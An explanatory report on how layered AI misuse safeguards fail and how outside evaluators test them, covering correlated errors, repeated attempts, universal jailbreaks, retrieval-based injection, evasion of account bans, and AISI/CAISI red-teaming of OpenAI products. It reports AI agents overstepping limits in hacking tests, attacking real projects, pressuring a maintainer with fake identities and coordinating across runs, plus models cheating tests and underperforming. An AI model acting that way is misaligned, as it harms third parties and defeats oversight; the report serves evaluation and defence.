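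Safeguard layers bought from different companies may still make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible causes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed more often on wrong answers if they had the same developer or architecture, and if they were more accurate. Neither result is about safety classifiers. If the pattern carries over to them, more accurate classifiers may also share more of their remaining mistakes.

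Even layers that have nothing in common can fail together, because some requests are harder to judge than others. Yang credits this result to Eckhardt and Lee, who studied independently developed software. The chatbot's 3% can arise in just this way. Suppose 40% of harmful requests are well disguised and the rest are plain:

| Layer | Misses among disguised requests | Misses among plain requests | Overall miss rate |
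|---|---|---|---|
| Input check | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| Refusal training | 50% | 0% | 20% |
| Output check | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Within each group, the layers are independent. The input check removes every plain request, so only disguised ones reach the later layers. The share of all requests that get through every layer is 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.60, again 3%.

It is hard to tell how much of a measured overlap comes from difficulty. In Yang's data, the share for pairs of judges ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on how Yang scored difficulty and counted misses. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards on two older open models. They attributed 71% of the overlap to difficulty on one model and 34% on the other, excluding pairs with the strongest safeguard. The cause of the overlap matters because a developer can replace a layer that shares a design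 flaw with another, but a request that is hard for every available method will probably be hard for the replacement too.

Training methods meant to prevent a model's own harmful actions raise the same problem. Dung and Mai compared seven such methods against seven conditions that could make them fail, such as a model that learns early to pretend to share its developers' goals. Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and using a weaker overseer to train a stronger model all fit easily into current practice, but they share almost all their weaknesses. For example, all three depend on answers being easier to judge than to produce.

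Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge, which may expose a model that is only pretending. Representation engineering finds and changes patterns inside the model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In their table, the only weakness that clearly affects both methods is that a model may apply what it learned in training to new situations in dangerous ways. They reached these judgements by argument, not experiment, and call their analysis exploratory. They identify conditions in which two methods might fail together but don't estimate how likely this is.

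### Common-cause failure in engineering

Reliability engineers have long dealt with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safety devices at once. A standard measure is the beta factor, the probability that a failure has a common cause that also disables the other devices. A beta of 0.1 means that one failure in ten has such a cause. Software engineers met the same problem when they had several teams write the same program separately, hoping that the versions would fail on different inputs. Some versions failed on the same inputs, and Yang cites work by Knight and Leveson that measured how often this happened.

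Eslamimehr applies the idea to AI safeguards. Let γ be the probability that a request meets a weakness common to all the layers, and assume that the layers fail independently on all other requests. Then

P(all miss) ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

Suppose that 1% of harmful requests exploit a common weakness, and that the chatbot's original miss rates apply to the other 99%. In the worst case, where the weakness always defeats every layer, about 1.6% of harmful requests get through. A fourth layer that misses 10% of the other requests that reach it would lower this to 1.06%, and a fifth with the same miss rate would lower it to 1.006%. Adding or improving layers could not lower it below 1% while they all share the weakness, so a developer who needs a rate of 0.5% has to find and reduce the weakness itself.

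Eslamimehr recommends variety in vendors, training data, types of input and written policies. Yang's results support variety but suggest that changing vendors achieves little if both layers are language models reading the same text. Using a different kind of mechanism seemed to help in Yang's results. Anthropic's pairing of a probe with a classifier also combines two different kinds of mechanism.

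### The effect of trying again

So far the calculations cover a single request, but an attacker can usually try again. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A safeguard that stops 99.4% of harmful requests offers little protection against someone who can make a few hundred attempts. If each attempt independently has a 0.6% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is about 95%.

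Account-level monitoring limits the number of attempts. Suppose the developer has a 5% chance of closing the account after each failed attempt. Each attempt then succeeds 0.6% of the time and fails and leads to closure 4.97% of the time; otherwise, the attacker can try again. The chance of success before closure is 0.6 / (0.6 + 4.97), or about 11%. An attacker who needs two separate harmful answers gets both from one account only about 1% of the time.

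New accounts undo much of this. Ten accounts give the attacker a 68% chance of at least one success, and 27 give about 95%. An account lasts 18 tries on average, so 27 accounts provide nearly 500 tries, about as many as the attacker needed without any closures. Closing accounts makes attacks slower and more expensive but doesn't change the chance of success on each try. How much it protects depends on how hard it is to open another account and whether the developer can recognise that several accounts belong to the same person. A verified identity is much harder to replace than an email address.

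Overlapping failures make persistence considerably cheaper:

| | Independent failures | Overlapping failures |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that get past all three layers | 0.6% | 3% |
| Tries for a 95% chance of success, without closures | 498 | 99 |
| Chance of success with one account | 11% | 38% |
| Accounts for a 95% chance of success | 27 | 7 |

Real attempts are rarely independent. A classifier will normally give the same text the same score each time, so repeating an identical request may gain nothing. But an attacker can learn from each refusal, which raises the chance of success on later attempts. Bengio and colleagues estimate that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time within ten attempts, which would correspond to roughly 7% per attempt if attempts were independent. For future tests, Eslamimehr plans to report the average harmfulness of repeated answers separately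 from the worst answer in a fixed number of attempts, because a low average can hide an occasional serious failure.

### The cost to harmless requests

Each layer also blocks some harmless requests. If each of the chatbot's three layers has a false-positive rate of 1%, and their errors are independent, together they block 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, of harmless requests.

Most requests to a chatbot are harmless, so wrongly blocking even a small share of them can affect many people. Suppose the chatbot receives a million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones a day. If the layers are independent, adding the output check stops an average of 1.4 more harmful requests a day and blocks about 9,800 more harmless ones, or 7,000 harmless requests for each harmful one. This trade-off may be acceptable if the harmful answer could help somebody make a biological weapon, but hardly if it would contain only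 a rude joke. Developers can block fewer harmless requests by using a cascade like Anthropic's.

Similar layers give weaker protection against attackers, but their overlap can also reduce the total share of harmless requests they block. If the three layers wrongly blocked exactly the same harmless requests, the total would stay at 1%.

Layers can also interfere with one another. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested their seven safeguards on 100 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. When they ran each safeguard separately, 60 of the prompts were refused by at least one. If the errors had been independent, that number would have been 81, so the safeguards' mistakes overlapped. But the complete set refused 83 prompts, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. Two of the safeguards change the prompt or its context, and this seems to have caused refusals that neither produced alone.

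Most of the layers in that experiment added very little security to offset this drawback. The strongest, a safety classifier, reduced the attack success rate from 74% to 3% by itself but refused 26% of the harmless prompts. With all seven layers together, 2% of attacks succeeded, which was not a statistically reliable improvement over the classifier alone. The models were old and the prompts were deliberately difficult, so the percentages would probably be quite different for a commercial product.

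### Attackers who adapt

All these formulas treat a layer's miss rate as fixed, but it also depends on the requests people send. An attacker who notices that disguised requests work better will stop sending plain ones. Against the chatbot in the table of disguised and plain requests, this raises the chance of success from 3% to 7.5% per try, even though the safeguards haven't changed. At that rate, 39 tries are enough for a 95% chance of at least one success.

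Attackers can also choose a route that some layers do not cover. In an example with invented figures, Darapaneni and colleagues show three layers reducing a direct attack's chance of success to 6%. The chance is 42% when the attack is hidden in a document that the model retrieves, largely because the input check never examines that document. If a layer cannot detect an attack at all, its miss rate for that attack is 100%, so multiplying by that rate does not lower the attack's estimated chance of success.

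In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the strongest safeguard let through 3% of attacks of one kind and 19% of another. Without that safeguard, attackers would be expected to get past the other six layers on 47% of the harmful tasks, based on attacks against each layer separately, but attacks on the six together succeeded on 57%. The attackers had used different prompts against each layer, whereas the probability formulas describe a single request that meets every layer. A developer therefore cannot get the missing conditional rates by combining the results of separate attacks.

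### Miss rates in real use

Nobody has published reliable miss rates for the complete set of safeguards around a major commercial model in ordinary use. To calculate one, a developer would have to know how many harmful requests got through, including those that nobody noticed. Test collections avoid this problem because their makers label every request in advance, but those requests may differ a good deal from what users send. Yang's fixed rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in two collections and 53% in a third, with no attacker trying to evade them.

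The answer can also depend on what counts as a miss. One of Yang's judges had a miss rate of 1.4% if referring an action to a person counted as catching it, and 9.8% if it did not. The lower figure is appropriate only if someone reviews those referrals in time and makes the right decision, which Yang's experiment did not test.

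## How do outsiders test a set of safeguards?

Ordinary use does not reveal every failure, so outside evaluators attack the safeguards and record how far they get. They can test the model with the safeguards off, with only one layer running, or in the complete product as customers use it.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | What the model could do for someone who got past every layer | How hard it is to get past them |
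| One layer alone | Where that layer is weak | Whether another layer would catch the same attack |
| Full deployed system | What an attacker with a given skill and budget can still get | Which layer did the work, unless the developer reveals it |

### What the model can do with its safeguards off

Before releasing GPT-5.5 in 2026, OpenAI gave two versions of it to both the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which are government bodies. One version was representative of the launch model, and the other refused fewer cybersecurity requests, so its refusals would hide less of its ability. OpenAI reports in the model's system card that CAISI's experts used the launch version and switched to the more permissive one when the first refused their requests.

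On AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 66.7% of single attempts and solved 90.5% of the tasks at least once in five attempts. If every task had been equally hard for the model, it would have solved 99.6% of them in five attempts, so a few were probably too hard for it. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take an expert 20 hours. AISI judged that the model may be able to attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once somebody has gained access to them.

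Such a score can be too low or too high. AISI limited how much text the model could process in each attempt, and performance was still rising at the limit, so an attacker who pays for more computing may get further. But the simulated network had no defenders, and models sometimes cheat. The technology news site The Decoder reports that all five models AISI checked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests tried to get around the rules, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. A model that uses a forbidden shortcut can appear to have a hacking skill it lacks, unless someone checks how it found the answer.

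"Safeguards off" can mean that an evaluator receives a version of the model with less refusal training, or the ordinary model without the classifiers around it. The ordinary model may still decline some requests. Testing either version helps to establish how much harm the safeguards have to prevent, but it doesn't measure how well the safeguards work.

### Testing one layer

OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on the model alone, so they test a single layer of its safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a version in which simulated attackers adapt and escalate over several turns. If the model gives harmful help, the developer knows that refusal training failed, because the test included no classifier that could also have failed.

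The biology tests of GPT-5.5 show how much the results for one layer can differ from those for the whole product. Persistent experts got the model itself to give harmful answers. However, OpenAI reports that a classifier that reasons about safety identified the high-priority jailbreaks, and that the launch configuration blocked every serious jailbreak testers had found and verified. Much of the product's protection therefore depended on that classifier.

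### How AISI and CAISI tested OpenAI's products in 2025

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how government testers moved between testing parts of a system and testing the whole. In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It continued through the July release of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and the August release of GPT-5.

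AISI had much more access than a customer would. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, model versions with some protections removed, and internal guidance on what counted as biological misuse. AISI could also read the chain of thought of OpenAI's safety monitors, which are themselves models, to look for the reasoning errors that let an attack through. OpenAI switched off selected safeguards so AISI could attack the others separately, and it built special configurations in response to AISI's results.

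AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again. The teams met about once a week. AISI was looking for universal jailbreaks, and over the summer it produced more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. In response, OpenAI changed the product's software, corrected how it enforced its policies, and trained its classifiers further. OpenAI also measured improvements to its monitors using the universal jailbreaks that AISI had found against them.

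Testing the complete product was especially useful. AISI found configuration faults that let harmful material enter or leave without triggering moderation. Tests of a classifier alone would probably have missed these faults, as well as the software error around Anthropic's 2025 classifiers.

Towards the end, AISI still found universal attacks on the full moderation system, but they required sophisticated techniques, and developing them set off many warnings. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger and that monitoring would probably flag a real attacker and eventually lead to a ban. This is a reasonable inference, but the exercise did not test it, because OpenAI had disabled account bans for AISI. The testers never had to start again under another name, so the exercise also did not test whether OpenAI could recognise a banned attacker who returned.

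AISI also had tools and information that an ordinary attacker lacks. This access helps experts find faults because they can test more in a few months. But the results overstate the remaining risk, since some of the faults would have been very hard to find without that access.

CAISI examined a different danger, that an outsider might take over an agent working for an honest user. It received early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the product was built, and later attacked the released version and found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computers the agent could access in that session and to impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into.

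CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. It then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A tester who tried each weakness separately would have reported that the safeguards worked.

OpenAI took no more than one business day to fix the two software flaws that CAISI found. That is a very good result, but it is not a typical repair time for a safeguard. OpenAI gives no repair times for AISI's reports, some of which required more classifier training and so presumably took longer to address.

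### How long an expert needs

The number of vulnerabilities testers find depends on how hard they look, so it is a poor way to compare systems. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has instead measured how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. Finding and applying a publicly known attack for biological misuse took 10 minutes on the older system, while developing a new attack took more than seven hours on the newer one, roughly 40 times as long. The attacks then worked on 98% of requests to the older system and 89% of requests to the newer one.

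AISI had nevertheless found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The improvement was also uneven. For one model, an expert needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests but only 10 minutes for another kind of request. Jailbreaking an open-weight model took about 20 minutes. More capable models were hardly any better protected. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes most of the difference to how much effort developers put into their defences.

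The 40-fold figure compares the 10 minutes it took to apply a known attack with the seven hours it took to invent a new one. The 10 minutes exclude the time originally spent discovering the older attack. This is the relevant comparison for a would-be attacker, who can simply look up published attacks. But if someone publishes the newer attack and the developer doesn't fix the vulnerability, later attackers won't need seven hours either. The figures also come from only two searches, and another expert might have been faster or slower.

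The time an expert needs to get past safeguards is a poor guide to what a novice could do, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) expects a novice to need far longer. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* also warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the measure does not capture whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them. The hours also don't reflect whether the attacker gets caught. Seven hours of attempts that trigger no warning are much more dangerous than seven hours in which the attacker loses a dozen accounts.

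Automation weakens the measure further. In February 2026, AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, according to AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. An attacker with such a tool can use computing power instead of hours of expert work. Developers can also automate their searches. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to look for universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, equivalent to running one A100 chip for about 80 years.

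Despite that search, AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's summary of the GPT-5.6 system card. The jailbreaks worked in long agent tasks and appeared not to reduce the model's performance. OpenAI reproduced and fixed the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

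*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures the strength of safeguards in money instead of time. The research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It tested all four under the same conditions, and the estimated costs differed by more than a factor of 100. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it found no universal jailbreak that would cost less than an estimated $14,000.

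AISI's results for GPT-5.6 seem to conflict with this, but AISI tested versions from before the launch, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses AISI found. FAR.AI published its results nearly three weeks after the launch. Its cost figure also depends on the attacks it ran, so a better attack might cost less. A price in dollars is easier to compare across models than an expert's hours, but it may not be possible to buy some of the skills AISI uses in its tests.

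### The repair of GPT-5.5 that AISI could not check

The last step of the cycle failed in AISI's test of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. After six hours of expert work, AISI had a universal jailbreak that got harmful answers to every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn agent tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify that the final configuration worked.

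Accounts differ on the reason. The Decoder places the problem in "the deployed version", which would suggest that customers received a faulty product. OpenAI's system card attributes it to a configuration issue "in the version provided", meaning the copy AISI had for its test. This report follows the system card because it is the primary document. By that account, OpenAI released the model without confirmation of the repair from the people who had broken the earlier version, though this does not show that the product was faulty on release.

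OpenAI also ran separate campaigns with outside testers, and it reports that the final configuration blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks they found and verified. This is reassuring about known attacks, but OpenAI doesn't make the same claim about AISI's jailbreak. A developer can also block one attack without removing the weakness behind it. AISI could have checked for this by trying variations on its own attack, but that test was missing.

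Six hours for a cyber jailbreak may represent considerable progress, even though the attack succeeded completely. The better-defended system in AISI's 2025 comparison took slightly longer, at seven hours, but that figure was for biology, usually the most heavily protected subject. In the same report, AISI needed only 10 minutes for a non-biological jailbreak of another model.

A retest is useful only if the evaluator knows that the tested version matches the one on sale, and an outsider needs the developer's internal records to confirm this.

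### Turning the results into a safety case

A test result alone does not settle whether a developer should release a model, because someone still has to judge whether a finding such as "an expert needed six hours" means the risk is acceptable. A safety case is meant to make that connection. AISI describes it as a structured argument that a system is safe within a particular training or deployment context.

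The AI Security Institute published principles for evaluating misuse safeguards in February 2025. In May 2025 it published an example safety case for such safeguards, by Clymer and others (2025), under the heading "Making safeguard evaluations actionable".

Suppose a developer wants to argue that its chatbot adds little to the danger of biological attacks by people without advanced training. Put as simply as possible, the argument might run:

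1. Without safeguards, the model would give such people a certain amount of dangerous help.
2. With all safeguards running, few of them could get that help within the time and money they have.
3. Monitoring would stop most of those who kept trying.
4. The system on sale has the same safeguards as the system that evaluators tested.
5. If claims 1 to 4 are true, the remaining risk is acceptably low.

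Tests with the safeguards off support claim 1, and tests of the full system support claim 2. Tests of single layers don't support either claim directly, but if claim 2 is false, they help the developer find and fix the fault. They also show whether the argument depends on one classifier.

A count of warnings is not enough to support Claim 3, because an attacker who opens a new account after a ban still knows everything they learned on the old one. The case therefore depends on how hard it is for a banned attacker to return, which AISI's 2025 exercise with OpenAI did not examine.

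The unfinished check of GPT-5.5 concerns claim 4. If the released version differs from the tested one, even excellent test results give limited support to the conclusion. Extra evidence for claim 1 or claim 3 does not remove that limit.

Claim 5 is the hardest to support by testing. Its truth depends on how many people would attempt an attack, how persistent they would be and how much harm society should accept. Red-teaming can't measure any of these, so two careful people could agree on every test result and still disagree on whether to release the model, though a safety case at least makes them state where they disagree.

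The argument also goes out of date, because a new universal jailbreak can suddenly make claim 2 false. A sensible developer therefore states in advance which findings would lead it to reassess the argument. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI committed to running automated attacks continuously after release and to reproducing, fixing and retesting reported jailbreaks. These commitments keep the evidence current, but they don't specify how bad a finding would have to be before OpenAI withdrew or restricted the model.

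### When the test itself causes harm

Testing a model with its safeguards off removes the layers that normally protect other people from it. A test of this kind went wrong at AISI in July 2026.

The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which AISI tested seven models on simulated networks. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full abilities, and had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

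In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs and Sol in one of 35, since both of Sol's actions came from the same run. These rates are not reliable because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. A single agent's behaviour may therefore have affected several results.

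AISI identifies several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs faulty instructions made it seem impossible to solve within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. Nobody had told them to avoid using the internet in this way. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as the models improved.

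AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the security alert, but the alert came on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. General security monitoring detected the unusual traffic. AISI had no system for monitoring the evaluation as it ran.

Other testers had similar problems. AISI disclosed its incident on 4 August, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second independent testing organisation made disclosures the same day. Anthropic has assessed four incidents in cybersecurity tests of Claude models, all in environments that one outside partner built. These models also ran without their cyber safeguards. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the worst incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed.

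AISI opened the internet connection deliberately, while Anthropic's partner did so by mistake. A rule against internet access would have prevented only the first problem, because preventing the second required someone to check that the rule was in force. Finding all the cases also took a long time. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of test runs and reported three incidents. In August, a fourth incident, from January, turned up in records it had overlooked. A wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

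Anthropic then checked which of its safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it had studied in depth. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three, and the classifiers that guard autonomous work in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would have blocked two. New monitors that read a model's chain of thought after the event would have missed the worst incident, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic ran these tests on its own products, but the results are among the few that compare several layers on the same real failures.

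Evaluators have begun to put safeguards around their tests. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that it now requires a positive reason for granting internet access, and that it is adding finer network controls, live monitoring that can block an action, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. These measures make outside testing slower and more expensive, and smaller organisations may struggle to afford it.

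A fully simulated test avoids endangering strangers. AISI ran one on GPT-6 Astra and found that the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. In OpenAI's own shortcut test, by contrast, Sol often attacked the test equipment and Astra never did. Both results can be correct because the tests gave the models different incentives to misbehave, but anyone who relied only on OpenAI's test would have missed Astra's tendency to attack supply chains.

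Simulated tests can be less reliable because the model may recognise them. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so roughly 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the lower rate to the real world. Evaluators still cannot simply dismiss such behaviour as a model playing along with a simulation. When Anthropic edited the record of the original incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

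## What information do outside evaluators need?

To conclude anything about a chatbot's safety, an evaluator needs both its answers to test requests and contextual information, meaning facts about the system, its developer and its alternatives that the answers do not reveal. Five kinds of contextual information matter for layered safeguards.

| Information | Conclusion it permits | Likely mistake without it |
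|---|---|---|
| Exact configuration tested | The result applies to the product on sale | Treating a test copy as the product |
| Model variants and reasoning traces | The model cannot do a task, or can but declined | Mistaking a refusal for inability |
| Monitoring coverage and misuse records | The developer would probably notice and stop a persistent attacker | Assuming a ban that would never happen, or ignoring one that would |
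| Training and design documents | The tests covered the places where the safeguards are likely to be weak | Testing only where they are strong |
| Abilities of weaker or free tools | The model adds a certain amount of risk | Blaming the model for help that anyone can get elsewhere |

### What each kind of information adds

Two copies of the same model can behave differently if the developer changes a filter's threshold, the tools the model can use, or the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading developers, calls this configuration drift. A company may also route requests differently for only some users or at certain times of day. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an assessment should disclose, including the system tested,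 its tools, the methods used to draw out its abilities and the checks on the results. These disclosures establish what the evaluator tested, but someone still has to confirm that customers get the same system.

Model variants help evaluators separate what a model can do from what it is willing to do. Anthropic gives outside testers a version of its model trained against harmful behaviour, a version without that training, or both. The version without that training is still an imperfect guide to ability. For example, Anthropic's own version of Mythos 5 tended to consider refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks, although the company did not think this significantly affected its conclusions. Reasoning traces can reveal such cases. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability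 Evaluations* that reading a model's chain of thought helps evaluators distinguish a refusal from a limit on what the model can do. This works less well for a model like GPT-6 Astra, which has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought.

To judge monitoring, an evaluator needs to know which products and customers it covers, how quickly anyone acts on a warning, and what misuse the developer has already found. Charnock and colleagues say developers should disclose at least the types of incident they track and their known vulnerabilities. With more access, evaluators would also see the filters' thresholds and measured performance.

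Training and design documents help evaluators decide what to test. For example, a developer might disclose how much dangerous material got past its data filters in each language. If the filters worked badly in one language, evaluators should test the model in that language. Design documents can also show that two classifiers follow the same written rules and so may share the same gaps.

Finally, evaluators need a baseline. In a trial on novel chemical agents, Anthropic gave seven chemists with doctorates access to Mythos 5 and three others only the internet. It reports that the model helped significantly more than the internet alone. With only three people in the comparison group, however, one unusually good or bad chemist could change the result a lot. The trial also didn't compare Mythos 5 with a rival's model or an open-weight model, which an attacker might use instead. Baselines can also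 mislead over time. If every developer compares its new model with the others' latest, each can truthfully report a small increase in risk while the total risk keeps rising.

### Three hundred tries without a failure

Suppose an evaluator draws 300 requests at random from a large collection of harmful biology requests and sends them to a chatbot. None gets a harmful answer. If each request independently has a probability p of getting one, the chance of this clean result is

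(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the failure rate were 1%, 300 independent tries would produce no failures about 5% of the time, and a higher rate would make this result less likely. An evaluator who sees no failures in 300 tries can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. For n tries without a failure, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% would take about 3,000 such tries.

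Even the 1% bound is not very reassuring. At a failure rate of 1%, an attacker who made 300 independent tries would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The bound also applies only to requests like those in the collection. Let c be the share of real attackers' requests that resemble it. The test gives no information about the rest, which might always succeed, so the upper bound for all requests is

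c × 1% + (1 − c) × 100%

If the collection represents 90% of what attackers send, the upper bound is about 11%. Attackers also look for requests that nobody has tested, so the collection's coverage may fall over time. The 300 tries may not be independent. If they were ten ideas, each reworded 30 times, they could provide little more evidence than ten tries, and ten clean tries give an upper bound of 26%.

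The conclusion changes again if the developer exempted the testers' accounts from closure, as OpenAI did for AISI in 2025. The clean result then covers only the layers that act on each request. An ordinary attacker might do worse than the testers because their account could be closed. If monitoring would close an account after 40 tries, an attacker with a 1% chance of success per try would have a 33% chance of succeeding with that account. The evaluator can count this protection only if the developer's records show when warnings appeared and whether anyone would have acted on them.

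An exemption can also make the product look safer than it is. Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. Suppose a similar system became stricter after the testers' first 20 tries but left their account open. The remaining 280 tries would have tested a stricter product than a new customer gets, so only the first 20 would apply to a new account. With 20 clean tries instead of 300, the upper bound rises from 1% to 14%. An attacker could avoid the stricter version by changing accounts every 20 tries.

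Suppose the model itself refused 240 of the 300 test requests, the output classifier blocked harmful answers to the other 60, and the developer then replaces that classifier just before release. The model should still refuse the 240, but the new classifier may not block the answers to the other 60, so the failure rate on these requests could be anywhere from zero to 20% until someone repeats the test. An evaluator with records of which safeguard stopped each request can start by resending the 60, but without those records has to resend all 300. If the developer trained the new classifier on the evaluator's requests, the retest also needs new requests, because the classifier may have learned to block only the old ones.

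### Fable 5's hidden limits

A safeguard can also mislead an evaluator who doesn't know about it, as Fable 5's original limits on help with frontier AI development could have. Willison (2026) quotes the original system card, which stated that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic would weaken the model's answers by changing the prompt, shifting the model's activations in a chosen direction, or further training a small number of its parameters. According to the passage thezvi quotes, Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

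The affected requests are a tiny share of ordinary use, but they could be most of what an evaluator sends when testing how much Fable 5 could speed up AI research. The evaluator might then conclude that the model lacks this ability. A random sample of 1,000 ordinary requests would probably contain none of the affected ones, so a broad check would not reveal the problem.

The mistake would also affect later tests. An evaluator who thinks a model can't do a task has no reason to look for ways around a safeguard. Someone who got around it or stole the weights could then have a more capable model than the evaluator expected.

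Anthropic had disclosed that the safeguard existed, but on page 13 of a 319-page document, and nobody outside the company could tell which answers it had weakened. The company argued that enforcing the restriction avoided helping those most willing to break its terms. Hiding the safeguard has some merit, since such users can tell from a visible block when to try different wording. But a developer can keep a safeguard secret from the public and still tell evaluators about it in confidence, either by labeling each affected answer for them or by giving them a copy of the model without the safeguard.

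*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported the company's apology a day after the launch but mentioned no outside test that the limits had spoiled. Now that the fallback is visible, an evaluator can count the affected tasks and repeat them on a version without the safeguard.

### The case against relying on answers alone

Testers have black-box access when they can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues in detail that this is not enough. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so evaluators have to guess which ones matter. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee that a system is safe. In the 300-try example, the extra assumption is that attackers' requests resemble the ones in the test.

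Casper and colleagues add that black-box testers cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain itself does not solve this, because its explanations often do not match how it reached the answer.

They therefore recommend two further kinds of access. White-box access covers the model's weights, its activations and its gradients, which show how small internal changes would affect the output. It also lets evaluators train the model further to look for dormant abilities. Outside-the-box access, as they call it, covers information such as training methods, deployment details and the developer's test results.

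White-box access can help an evaluator test for flattery, such as whether a model changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users. An evaluator with only black-box access has to collect answers and look for a pattern, but one who can see the model's activations can also check whether its internal state distinguishes the two groups. If it does not, that is stronger evidence than any number of even-handed answers that the model won't flatter the groups differently.

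Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, liken current black-box methods to asking a machine whether it is safe. This is an exaggeration, since red-teamers observe what a system does rather than relying on what it says about its own safety. White-box methods can't guarantee safety yet either. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the tools for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect, and that nobody has scaled a thorough analysis to large models.

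There is also a good case for keeping black-box tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits need at least black-box access because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system being audited. Black-box access also avoids some of the risks of deeper access and works whatever the system's internal design. The paper goes too far in calling the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, since a model may act differently when it recognises a test, and testers may have a different configuration from customers. But a test of the product might reveal that a developer had switched off a filter, which studying the weights would not. Evaluators therefore need both deeper access and access to the finished product.

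### How much access, and how much assurance

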